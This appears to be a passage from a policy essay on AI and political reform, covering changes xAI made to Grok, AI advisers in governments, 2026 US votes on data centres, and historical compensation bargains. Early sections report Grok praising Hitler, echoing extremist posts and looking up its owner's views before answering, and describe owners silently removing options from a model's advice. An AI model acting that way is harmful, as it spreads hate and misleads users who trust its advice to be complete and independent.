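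On 4 July Elon Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Over the following days xAI added to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a company places ahead of every conversation. It instructed Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims, and later apologised. It blamed a separate code change, active for about 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users.

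Two days after the Hitler posts, Musk apologised for Grok's "idiotic response" that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility, which Musk had publicly warned about for years.

In September 2025 the *New York Times* measured the effect of these changes by putting 41 political questions from a University of Chicago polling organisation to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July the answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. Musk's company could evidently shift the model's politics within weeks, but not very precisely.

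An owner may influence a model's answers without giving an order. When xAI released Grok 4 that same July, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a contentious question. The company explained that the model had inferred that it should look up what xAI or Musk thought, since xAI had made it. xAI then added an instruction for the model to rely on independent analysis.

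Some corrections were clearly necessary, since no responsible company would have left the praise of Hitler in place. The question about threats to civilisation has no factual answer, so changing the reply did not correct an error. The answer on political violence is the best test of the three, because people can count attacks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, counted 112 deaths from right-wing attacks in the United States over the decade to 2025 and 13 from left-wing attacks. Grok had therefore been right about deaths since 2016, and its owner had been wrong. The institute also found that left-wing attacks outnumbered right-wing ones in the first half of 2025, so an answer covering only that year might have needed changing.

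### Filtering advice before a ruler hears it

Musk made his objections in public. Outsiders could read the July instructions because xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A company can change a model's training data without publishing anything.

Suppose a finance minister asks an AI model for ten ways to raise revenue, and its owner has trained it never to suggest a land tax. The minister receives ten sensible proposals and has no reason to think that any option was left out. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model the ruler blocks a reform he knows about, whereas here the owner blocks it before the minister or the citizens can see it.

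The minister could protect himself by asking models from different owners. If each of three owners had a 30% chance of suppressing a given proposal, for unrelated reasons, all three would suppress it less than 3% of the time. This protection fails when the owners want the same thing. They would all lose from a special tax on AI companies, so the minister would learn little more from three models leaving out that proposal than from one.

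Nobody has shown that the changes to Grok affected advice to any government, but such changes could in practice, because governments buy these models. Within a week of the Hitler posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, similar to those it gave xAI's main rivals.

Buyers can also filter the advice that models give. In the same month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. A rule like this could remove a real bias from official advice, but depending on who decides what is neutral, it could also filter out accurate answers that officials dislike.

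### Drafting law in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has come closest to asking an AI for reforms. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office and a system to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, official procedures and public services. The system is meant to track how laws affect people and the economy and regularly suggest amendments. The government expects it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Two months later the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

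An AI adviser that proposes amendments nobody requested could propose one its employers dislike, but the Emirates' rulers can easily ignore it. The country has no political parties, and its Federal National Council, half of whose members the rulers appoint, can only advise. The cabinet would probably agree to a recommendation to register companies faster, but it could decline one for an elected parliament without telling anyone. Published lists of the amendments the system suggested and those the cabinet adopted would be some of the best evidence available on whether rulers accept an AI's advice selectively.

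Language models make errors that sound plausible, and a country that drafts laws 70% faster has less time to find them. A cabinet would often be right to refuse some of the system's amendments.

### American agencies

The United States uses AI in government on a much larger scale. The official inventory, updated in April 2026 and cited in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), lists 3,611 uses of AI in federal agencies. The agencies rate 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact, which broadly means that the AI's output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The total shows how widely agencies use AI but is a poor measure of its influence, because software that summarises emails and a system that helps decide who receives a benefit each count as one use.

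Caputo points out that the same agencies are losing expert staff and independence. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. An agency head whose AI recommended something the president opposed would now have more reason to set the recommendation aside. Caputo is more hopeful about the technology, because courts and Congress could use AI to question large official records with little effort. He proposes that each agency keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of every system it uses. Such a file would also help outsiders see whether a model's advice changed after its owner updated it.

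What an AI tool can recommend depends on what officials ask it to do, as one American case shows. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk had led in its first months, had built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations, with the aim of eliminating half of them by January 2026. The housing department had used it on more than a thousand sections of regulation in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had misread several of them. The tool could influence which rules to cut, but people had set the target of one half before it reviewed any, so it could not recommend cutting only a tenth or making some rules stricter.

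Diella's planned work on tenders has the same limitation, as do most everyday uses of AI by officials. In 2025 *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which showed that he had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The first question might have led to a reform, but in asking it Kyle took for granted that faster adoption was desirable.

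Virginia's judges received risk scores and often departed from them. Resistance can't be judged the same way in Albania, where there is no public record of any important recommendation by Diella, or in the Soviet Union, where officials never built OGAS and so never received a national plan from it. These few cases came to public attention because they were new or scandalous, and none of the systems is superintelligent, so refusing their advice would often have been good judgement. A government could learn more by asking a capable model which powers the government should give up, and publishing the answer before deciding how to respond.

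## Elections, opinion polls and parliamentary debate about AI

Many voters have had to decide whether to accept a data centre near their homes, though hardly any have faced that choice about a reform proposed by an AI. Data centres, the large buildings full of servers that train and run AI models, became an issue in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which decided control of Congress for the rest of Donald Trump's term. Trump wanted companies to build data centres quickly, and his Republican Party lost both chambers.

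### Local votes on data centres

On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which was published after all 41 counts were in. Other published totals differ because trackers included different things and some published before every town had finished counting. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported 44 successful restrictions. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites the website Ballotpedia's total of 50 measures, which covers the whole year.

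Few of the results were close. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, the city of Trenton banned data centres above 25 megawatts with 80% of the vote, and Perry approved restrictions with 87%, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Across all the measures, about 77% of voters favoured restrictions. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that residents had started more than half of the measures. The organisers whom reporters interviewed were mostly neighbours of proposed sites, rather than the displaced professionals that the theory of counter-elites might predict.

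These votes restrict the industry less than the margins suggest. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) objects that the 40 measures were not all bans, since some set rules on zoning and approval. Many apply only to the largest sites or last only 180 days. In Ohio, most projects that already have permits will go ahead. National Law Review's lawyers expect some owners of existing data centres to benefit, because they will face less new competition and may be able to charge more. That extra income would be an economic rent from having got permission before the rules changed.

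The 41 places were also atypical of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where somebody is angry enough to organise one. The exception on 3 November was Harwood, a town of about 800 people in North Dakota. Roughly three quarters of its voters rejected extra review of industrial projects after the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against it. The Straits Times' *US midterms* quotes a councilman who feared that the developer would take its site out of the town's boundaries and the town would lose the tax revenue.

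Four weeks later, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer. About 65% of the 1,006 people who voted approved bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre and a large 30-year cut in its property tax. An opponent quoted in Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) thought the company's spending in the town, including $150,000 for the local schools, had helped win people over. Construction had begun in both towns before they voted, so residents who disliked the project may have concluded that they could no longer stop it and should at least get something from it. If so, compensation works partly because people feel they have already lost.

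### Candidates who ran against data centres

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and attacked him over $2.5 billion in tax breaks for developers. Brown won 50% to 45%. In South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline".

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres, though an advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some. Gina Hinojosa beat him after telling voters that the pause existed in name only and promising a real one. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe other Republicans who switched sides on data centres, including Ken Paxton, who lost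 the Texas Senate race.

The clearest local case may be a congressional district in southern New Jersey, where a company is building an AI data centre in Vineland. The Republican incumbent, Jeff Van Drew, supported the project but later backed away from it. He won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* describes hundreds of residents attending council meetings to object, and signs reading "Republicans for Mullock" in support of Van Drew's Democratic opponent. Estimating how much of the 20-point swing was due to the data centre would require comparing it with the swing in similar districts without one.

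Candidates who opposed data centres did not always win. In June, Congressman Blake Moore of Utah declined to oppose a very large project in his state and still beat a Republican challenger who had made it a central issue.

### Whether the issue decided the election

The research firm SSRS ran the main exit poll of 2026 for the Associated Press, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and MS Now, according to Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*. SSRS planned to interview about 75,000 voters before polls closed, mostly online and by phone, and another 25,000 at polling places in 15 states. Newspapers have attributed the poll to NBC and to CBS, but the figures those networks published don't confirm each other because they come from the same survey.

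In that survey, 56% of voters called data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Far more, nearly nine in ten, said the same of the cost of living, according to Cyprus Mail's *US midterms* (2026), and about as many said it of government corruption. Voters could name as many major factors as they liked. When they had to choose one issue from a list, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

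The most obvious rival explanation is that voters were punishing the president. CBS News (2026) put Trump's approval at 38%, on course to be the lowest for any president at a midterm election. Most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that he had been wrong to attack Iran. Democrats took 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House of Representatives, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. The exit poll gives little support to the view of an investment strategist, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the result looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

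CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed data centres backed Democrats. But about three quarters of all voters opposed having one nearby, so opponents would lean towards whichever party won the election. Most Republicans also opposed data centres, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) shows that Democrats beat their polling by 8.9 points in the Texas Senate race but by only 2 points in Ohio's. Data centres were a central issue in both states, so the issue alone cannot explain the surprise in Texas. It may still have won Democrats votes that the polls already reflected.

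Better evidence comes from comparing people by where they live. Hindustan Times' *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats* matched almost 150,000 respondents to the Economist/YouGov weekly survey with their nearest data centre. Among people within 2 km of one, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54% in May to 61% before the election, compared with a rise from 53% to 55% nationally. A model that predicted votes from respondents' demographics had shown little difference between the two groups until May, so the gap is less likely to merely reflect who lives near data centres.

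An extra shift of five points is large, but it affects few people. If 3% of voters lived that close to a data centre, it would have added only 0.15 points to the national Democratic vote, though that could decide a very close district. The effect would be larger if people who live further away also changed their vote, for instance because they share an electricity grid with one.

### Electricity bills

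High electricity prices are only partly a rival explanation, because voters often blame data centres for them. A year before the midterms, *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (Associated Press, 2025) reported that analysts attributed rising bills to utilities modernising the grid and protecting it from storms and wildfires, and to added demand from data centres and bitcoin miners. In Georgia, where Georgia Power's bills had risen six times in two years, Democrats had just unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities.

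A voter who is angry about an electricity bill of $175 a month may vote against the president, the utility or the data centre without having any opinion about AI. One way to tell such voters from opponents of AI would be to offer a data centre that paid for all its own power lines and generators, which only the voters angry about their bills should accept. Republicans in Congress proposed something similar in a bill to stop households from paying for grid upgrades that data centres need, but it did not pass, so the election did not test this.

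### Counting only winners or only losers

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claims that the members of Congress keenest on AI were the most likely to lose. The magazine had rated every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), and the day after the election it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. Its figure for senators is unclear because it describes two out of five as 60%.

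The article doesn't report how many boosters kept their seats, and the claim can't be assessed without that number. If 200 House Republicans stood for re-election and 170 of them were boosters, then about 8% of boosters lost, compared with 7% of the others, and enthusiasm for AI made almost no difference. If only 100 of the 200 were boosters, 13% of them lost, compared with 2% of the others. Newsweek reports that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, so in a year when Republicans lost heavily, most of the losers would have been friendly to data centres whatever voters thought about the issue. Even the missing number would not show whether enthusiasm for AI made incumbents lose, because those in marginal seats are more likely to lose and may also have different records on AI.

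The industry's opponents make the same mistake in reverse. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a temporary federal halt to building data centres, including 17 who took seats from Republicans. Slade and colleagues do not count the candidates who supported a halt and lost.

### What AI money bought

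Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on the elections. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stricter oversight and got half of its first $80 million from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

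NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent more than $63 million.

| Network | Candidates it backed | Elected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 48 | 41 | 85% |
| Public First | 17 | 10 | 59% |

These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and then lost seven of eight close races would also finish with 41 out of 48. Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Graham. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tally showing that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races.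 Backing safe candidates can still make sense for a donor who wants access to the winner.

Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The network spent more than $8 million against him in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, and he finished second to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and also supports a moratorium on data centres, so the industry's spending did not produce a nominee opposed to regulation.

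It is not clear that the spending against Bores caused his defeat either. Public First spent about $15 million on his side, nearly twice as much as his opponents. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI says that Bores was polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous and brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin favours regulation, so he has reason to prefer this account. The attacks may still have warned other state legislators that writing an AI law can make them a target, and election results would not show that effect.

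Elon Musk, who owns xAI, spent at least $445 million by NDTV Profit's count, far more than both networks together, though the money supported Republicans generally and was not only about AI. About $224 million of it went to Texas, where Republicans lost the races for governor and senator. Kunievsky's model assumes that elites can always shift public opinion by paying enough. Nobody knows how Texas would have voted without Musk's money, but it was evidently not enough to win either race. On the other side, Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres.

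### Opposing a building and opposing AI

In The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), researchers report on their August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults. In the survey, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. The researchers then asked respondents to explain their views in their own words.

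| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as use of water | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Most of these people would presumably object to an aluminium smelter that used as much water and power. The low figure for utility bills is surprising, given how often candidates and reporters mentioned bills. Perhaps people regard their bills as a national problem and think first of water and noise when someone asks about a building in their own town.

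Yet many Americans do distrust AI when pollsters ask about it directly. In the exit poll, two thirds of voters thought that AI would do society more harm than good, and 76% opposed a new data centre in their community. Even if everyone in the first group also opposed data centres, about one voter in ten would oppose one without thinking AI harmful on balance. CBS found that people who expect AI to help society are more open to living near a data centre. Either opinion could cause the other. A resident who loses a fight against a developer may come to dislike AI, and someone who fears that AI will take her job may oppose a data centre because it is the only part of the industry she can vote on.

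The Conversation's researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump had made support for data centres part of his programme, so someone who had recently turned against him might oppose data centres for that reason. The survey therefore cannot show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

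How high AI ranks among voters' concerns depends on how pollsters ask about it. In a Marquette University poll, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy as an issue. A politician could reasonably conclude that voters will punish her for supporting a data centre in her district but care much less about her position on AI in general.

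### How parliaments talk about AI and work

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of what politicians outside the United States think of AI. Chueri and Törnberg searched 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026, for those that connected AI with jobs, wages or working conditions.

The researchers first searched for words related to AI and automation in many languages, which produced 19,411 speeches. A language model then processed each speech in its original language and kept the 5,317 that concerned work. It recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. The researchers did not give the model the speakers' parties. On 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI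 and work. On 190 speeches chosen for being difficult, agreement fell to 85.8%.

Most of the responses politicians proposed (55.2%) involved helping firms adopt AI or investing in it. Another 21.8% involved regulating or restricting AI, and 20.6% involved training. Only 2.3% involved compensating workers, such as through income support or shorter hours, although many earlier researchers had expected politics to centre on compensation.

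| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Green | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulation and adoption |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Adoption and investment |
| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Adoption and investment |

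The percentages cover speeches that took a clear view, and one speech could describe both a threat and an opportunity.

Radical-right politicians, surprisingly, talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do, even though earlier studies found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Similarly, most Republican voters in the United States oppose a data centre nearby, while Republican members of Congress lean towards building more. Parties can evidently hold a position on AI that many of their voters do not share, at least while those voters care more about other issues.

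Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favour adoption, after controlling for ideology, country and year. This fits the argument that rulers gain from AI, but it could also be because ministers have to defend their own economic programme and opposition parties have to criticise it. The study does not show that entering government changes what politicians believe.

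Speeches about AI and work were rare, rising from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026, so most politicians may not yet have a settled view. The data also end in April 2026, before the American campaign against data centres peaked.

### Popular opposition and elite support

Trump stated his position more plainly than most heads of government. In August 2026 he wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies would strengthen their internal controls and use outside auditors. The accord may improve safety, but it is voluntary, so a company could withdraw without breaking any law, and it does not commit anyone to building less or more slowly.

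Some employees of AI companies have called for developers to slow down, although their jobs and often their savings depend on the industry's growth. This complicates Jedlička's prediction that owners and employees will form a loyal bloc. The employees' call is also stronger evidence of sincere concern than the same call from a competitor would be, because an employee has less to gain if a rival firm slows down.

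The elites are also divided. Anthropic's money helped elect supporters of regulation, while OpenAI's president funded opponents of regulation. The day after the midterms, Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centres, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). The Democrats who won in Texas and Georgia will soon join the governing elite, and they may become more favourable to data centres once they have to balance state budgets.

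In 2026 the visible opposition to AI came largely from the public, while much of the governing and business elite favoured expansion. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if elites were the main obstacle to transformative AI. Like the Luddites, the opponents faced a government that sided with the owners of the machines, but they could vote, and they usually won when they could vote directly on a data centre.

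None of this opposition was to a reform that an AI had proposed. The people of Trenton, Ohio, for example, did not vote on whether an AI should advise their city council.

Public distrust of AI may reduce the pressure on rulers to follow its advice. Citizens will punish a ruler for refusing a reform, as they do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, only if they believe that it would benefit them. If two thirds of voters expect AI to do more harm than good, many may doubt a land tax simply because an AI designed it. A cabinet of landowners could then reject the tax and present its refusal as resistance to AI. Pollsters could test for this effect by describing the same tax to two groups of voters and telling only one that an AI designed it. If support were much lower in that group, publishing an AI's advice would put less pressure on rulers than the model implies, and reformers might do better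 to have a trusted human commission check the plan and propose it under its own name.

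## Bargains and institutions that reduce resistance

A trusted human commission might win over voters who dislike AI, but it offers nothing to a minister who expects to lose his land or office through a reform. Reformers could compensate him, exempt what he already has, or change the procedure so that he cannot block the reform on his own. Governments have tried all three, with mixed results.

### What a pension would have to be worth

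In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler who refuses a 10% gain is certain to keep office if he blocks the reform and has a 70% chance of keeping it if he adopts. If staying in power under the old technology is worth 1 to him, adopting is worth 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77. Citizens could close the gap by promising a pension that he collects only if they remove him, which happens three times in ten. He accepts once

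0.77 + 0.3 × pension = 1

The pension must therefore also be worth about 0.77, though the match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. Office would be worth 1.1 to him after the reform, so the pension replaces about 70% of what he would lose. He needs a smaller pension if the reform is more valuable.

| Gain in output | Pension needed | Share of the value of office after the reform |
|---|---|---|
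| 5% | 0.88 | 84% |
| 10% | 0.77 | 70% |
| 15% | 0.48 | 42% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 17% |
| 24% or more | None | None |

A bigger gain from reform makes office worth more to the ruler, and if the gain is above 10%, blocking the reform also puts him at risk. An AI that redesigned a reform to deliver a 20% gain instead of 10% would cut the necessary pension by about three quarters.

Once the pension falls due, the citizens have little reason to pay it. Suppose the values above are yearly incomes and the ruler takes 20 of every 100 that the country produces. The reform raises the citizens' share from 80 to 88, a gain of 8 a year, while the pension would cost them about 15 a year. Before the reform, they face a 30% chance of having to pay, so the bargain costs them less than 5 a year on average and is well worth making. Once they have removed the ruler, they would be paying him nearly twice what they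 gain from the reform, and he would have no power to make them pay. If he thinks there is only an even chance that his successor will pay, the promised pension has to double to 1.53, which is more than the office itself is worth.

Rulers have some reason to distrust offers of asylum in return for giving up power. In 2003 Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia during a civil war and accepted asylum in Nigeria. Three years later Nigeria handed him over at the request of Liberia's new president, and a UN-backed court eventually sentenced him to 50 years in prison for helping rebels who committed atrocities in Sierra Leone. Few people would call that unjust, but it showed other dictators that asylum can be withdrawn.

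A promise of payment can be more believable if the payer is outside the country. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation offers African heads of state $5 million over ten years if they govern well and leave when their term ends, and a new government cannot cancel the payments. The foundation has found no winner in most years since the prize began in 2007. An outside party could also hold a larger sum and release it on the day a reform became law. Neither side would then have to trust the other, but voters might see the payment as little different from a bribe.

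### Paying slave-owners

Compensating people who stand to lose from a reform is easier when they would lose income but not power. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for slave-owners, about 40% of what the government spent in a year. That was roughly £25 for each of the 800,000 people it freed, and less than half of the owners' valuation.

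The owners could trust that they would be paid because the government had excellent credit and borrowed £15 million in 1835 to pay them promptly, so they did not depend on the goodwill of later parliaments. Planters also kept their estates and their control of the colonial assemblies. But the owners gave way partly because the Reform Act of 1832 had abolished many of their allies' seats, and a large revolt in Jamaica the winter before had shown how hard it might be to defend slavery.

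A similar offer failed in the United States. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln proposed that the federal government pay the slave states still in the Union if they freed their slaves. Most of those states' representatives in Congress refused, and one of their complaints was that nobody had provided the money.

The British bargain was deeply unjust. The people who had been enslaved received no compensation. The Act made most of those over six keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", without pay for up to 45 hours a week, until Parliament ended the arrangement in 1838. British taxpayers, including descendants of the enslaved, finished repaying the debt only in 2015. By compensating the owners, Parliament also accepted their claim that they were giving up legitimate property.

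Refusing to pay slave owners might have kept 800,000 people in slavery for longer. This is a serious argument for compensation, but its strength depends on how long the owners could have held out, which they had every reason to exaggerate. An AI designing buy-outs would face the same difficulty. If it always recommended paying whoever could obstruct a reform, people would have an incentive to acquire the power to obstruct.

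### Bonds for the samurai

The Japanese government that took power in 1868 had to pay inherited stipends to the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. These payments used about a third of its revenue, and in 1876 it converted them into government bonds. Holders of the smallest stipends received bonds worth up to 14 years of payments at 7% interest, which replaced about 98% of their stipend income. Holders of the largest received bonds worth five years of payments at 5%, which replaced only a quarter.

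The samurai had also lost privileges that bonds could not replace. Conscription had ended their monopoly on military service in 1873, and in 1876 the government banned them from wearing swords in public. The following year, about 30,000 men from Satsuma, in the south-west, rebelled under Saigō Takamori, who had helped bring the government to power. The government's army, which included many peasant conscripts, defeated them within eight months.

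Most of the about 400,000 samurai households did not rebel, so the Satsuma Rebellion does not show that the bonds were useless. Many samurai found work as officials, police officers and teachers, which restored some of their income and standing. Others used their bonds as capital for new banks. Bondholders also had a reason to want the government to survive, because a rebel victory might have left their bonds worthless. The government kept its formal promise, but it printed money to pay for the war, and the resulting inflation reduced what the interest could buy.

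Senior officials whose influence depends on knowing how the state works would lose some of that influence if AI took over much of the work of government. A guaranteed salary would make up for only part of this loss. They might care more about getting jobs auditing the AI's decisions, but that would put officials who resented the system in charge of judging it.

### Leaving old claims in place

Chinese reformers in the 1980s avoided taking much away from people by using a dual-track system, in which the state kept enforcing its existing plan but let people trade freely in anything beyond it. *Reform without Losers* (Lau, Qian and Roland, 2000) models this system.

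Suppose the plan obliges a steel mill to sell a factory 100 tonnes a year at 500 yuan a tonne, when the market price would be 800. If the state freed all prices at once, the factory would pay 30,000 yuan more a year and would probably fight the reform. Under the dual-track system, the factory still gets its 100 tonnes at 500, so it loses nothing. The mill is also free to make another 40 tonnes at a cost of 600 yuan each and sell them at 800, which earns it 8,000 yuan and benefits the new customers.

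In effect, the factory receives a subsidy of 30,000 yuan whatever it does next, which economists call a lump-sum transfer. Because the amount is fixed, it does not distort the factory's decisions. If a tonne of steel is worth only 650 yuan to the factory, it can resell the steel for 800 to someone with a better use for it.

An earlier version of *Reform Without Losers* stresses that the state must keep enforcing the plan. The mill would rather sell all 140 tonnes at 800, so the factory is protected only while the state makes the mill deliver. China's government was strong enough to do this. *Dual track reforms* (Che and Facchini, 2007) found that the method is less reliable where the state had only partly controlled the old market. People there can rearrange their contracts over time to profit from the gap between the two tracks, and some may end up worse off.

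Officials in China also exploited the gap between plan and market prices. Anyone who could buy a tonne of steel at the plan price and resell it made 300 yuan, and public anger at this profiteering fed the protests of 1989. The system protected incomes, but no one at the top had to give up power because the Communist Party stayed in charge throughout. It is therefore poor evidence about reforms that weaken a ruler.

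A land tax could follow the same principle by exempting today's land values and taxing only future increases. Britain's 1909 budget included a 20% duty on increases in land value, and the House of Lords, which was full of landowners, rejected the whole budget. They also objected to its increases in income tax and death duties. But the land duty required a valuation of all the land in the country, and landowners feared that a later government would use the valuation to tax them more heavily. An exemption for existing wealth reassures people only if they expect it to last. The budget passed after an election, and Parliament ended the Lords' veto in 1911 and repealed the land duty in 1920 because it had raised so little.

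### Voting on a whole package

Lawmakers can sometimes agree to limit their own power to block reforms. The United States had more military bases than it needed in the 1980s, but each base had a member of Congress to defend it. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* describes senators and representatives as traditionally reluctant to lose federal jobs at home. A member could also vote to save another's base in return for the same help later. In the decade before 1988, the Defense Department closed no major base.

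Congress then handed the choice to an independent commission. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon must follow lengthy process to shutter bases, cut excess military infrastructure* (2014), the commission reviews the department's proposals, visits bases, holds public hearings and writes its own list. The president can accept the list or send it back. Once he forwards it, the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the whole list within 45 days.

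*BRAC History*, an account of the base-closure commission's origins, explains why the 1988 law's all-or-nothing rule mattered. Neither the president nor Congress could add or remove individual bases, so a member could save one only by defeating the whole package and taking the blame. The favours that members used to trade no longer helped. Closures would also now go ahead if members did nothing. A president who supported the list could veto a resolution against it, so opponents might need two thirds of both chambers.

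It also helped that members voted to create the commission before they knew which bases would close. Suppose a list will close bases in 35 of 435 districts, and each closure costs its district $30 million a year and saves taxpayers $50 million. The total savings come to about $4 million per district. Before the list appears, a member with no inside knowledge expects his district to lose about $2.4 million and gain $4 million, so he votes for the commission. Afterward, 35 members find that their districts will each lose $26 million on balance, but the other 400 have no reason to help them block it. Uncertainty about who will lose therefore helps this reform pass, though it defeated a good reform in Fernández and Rodrik's example of a protected industry.

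According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures* (2013), Congress authorised military base-closure commissions in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the commission's list. Officials quoted by Roll Call estimated that the five rounds together were saving $12 billion a year.

The method stopped working when Congress had to decide whether to hold another round of base closures, the one choice it could still make freely. The Defense Department asked for a round in 2015, and Congress refused that request and several later ones. Trust had already suffered after 1995, when President Clinton tried to keep jobs at two large depots on the closure list, in California and Texas, by giving the work to private companies. The 2005 round then cost about $35 billion to carry out, compared with the $21 billion the commission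 had expected. By the time of the later requests, members with a vulnerable base were also no longer choosing in ignorance, because they could guess that it might be on the next list.

A parliament could use the same procedure for an AI's proposals. A commission would choose a package, perhaps a land tax, wage tax cuts and faster planning permits, and the package would become law unless parliament rejected all of it. This would overcome resistance from narrow groups that each wanted to save one privilege, but a cabinet that stood to lose power could refuse to set up the commission. Whoever appointed the commissioners or instructed the AI could also hide a bad measure among popular ones, and parliament could not remove it without rejecting the whole package.

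### An AI that drafts the compromise

If people must consent, an AI might help them find terms they can all accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to do this and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

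1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to choose the best ones.
4. The group ranked these and privately criticised the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements, and the group ranked those too.

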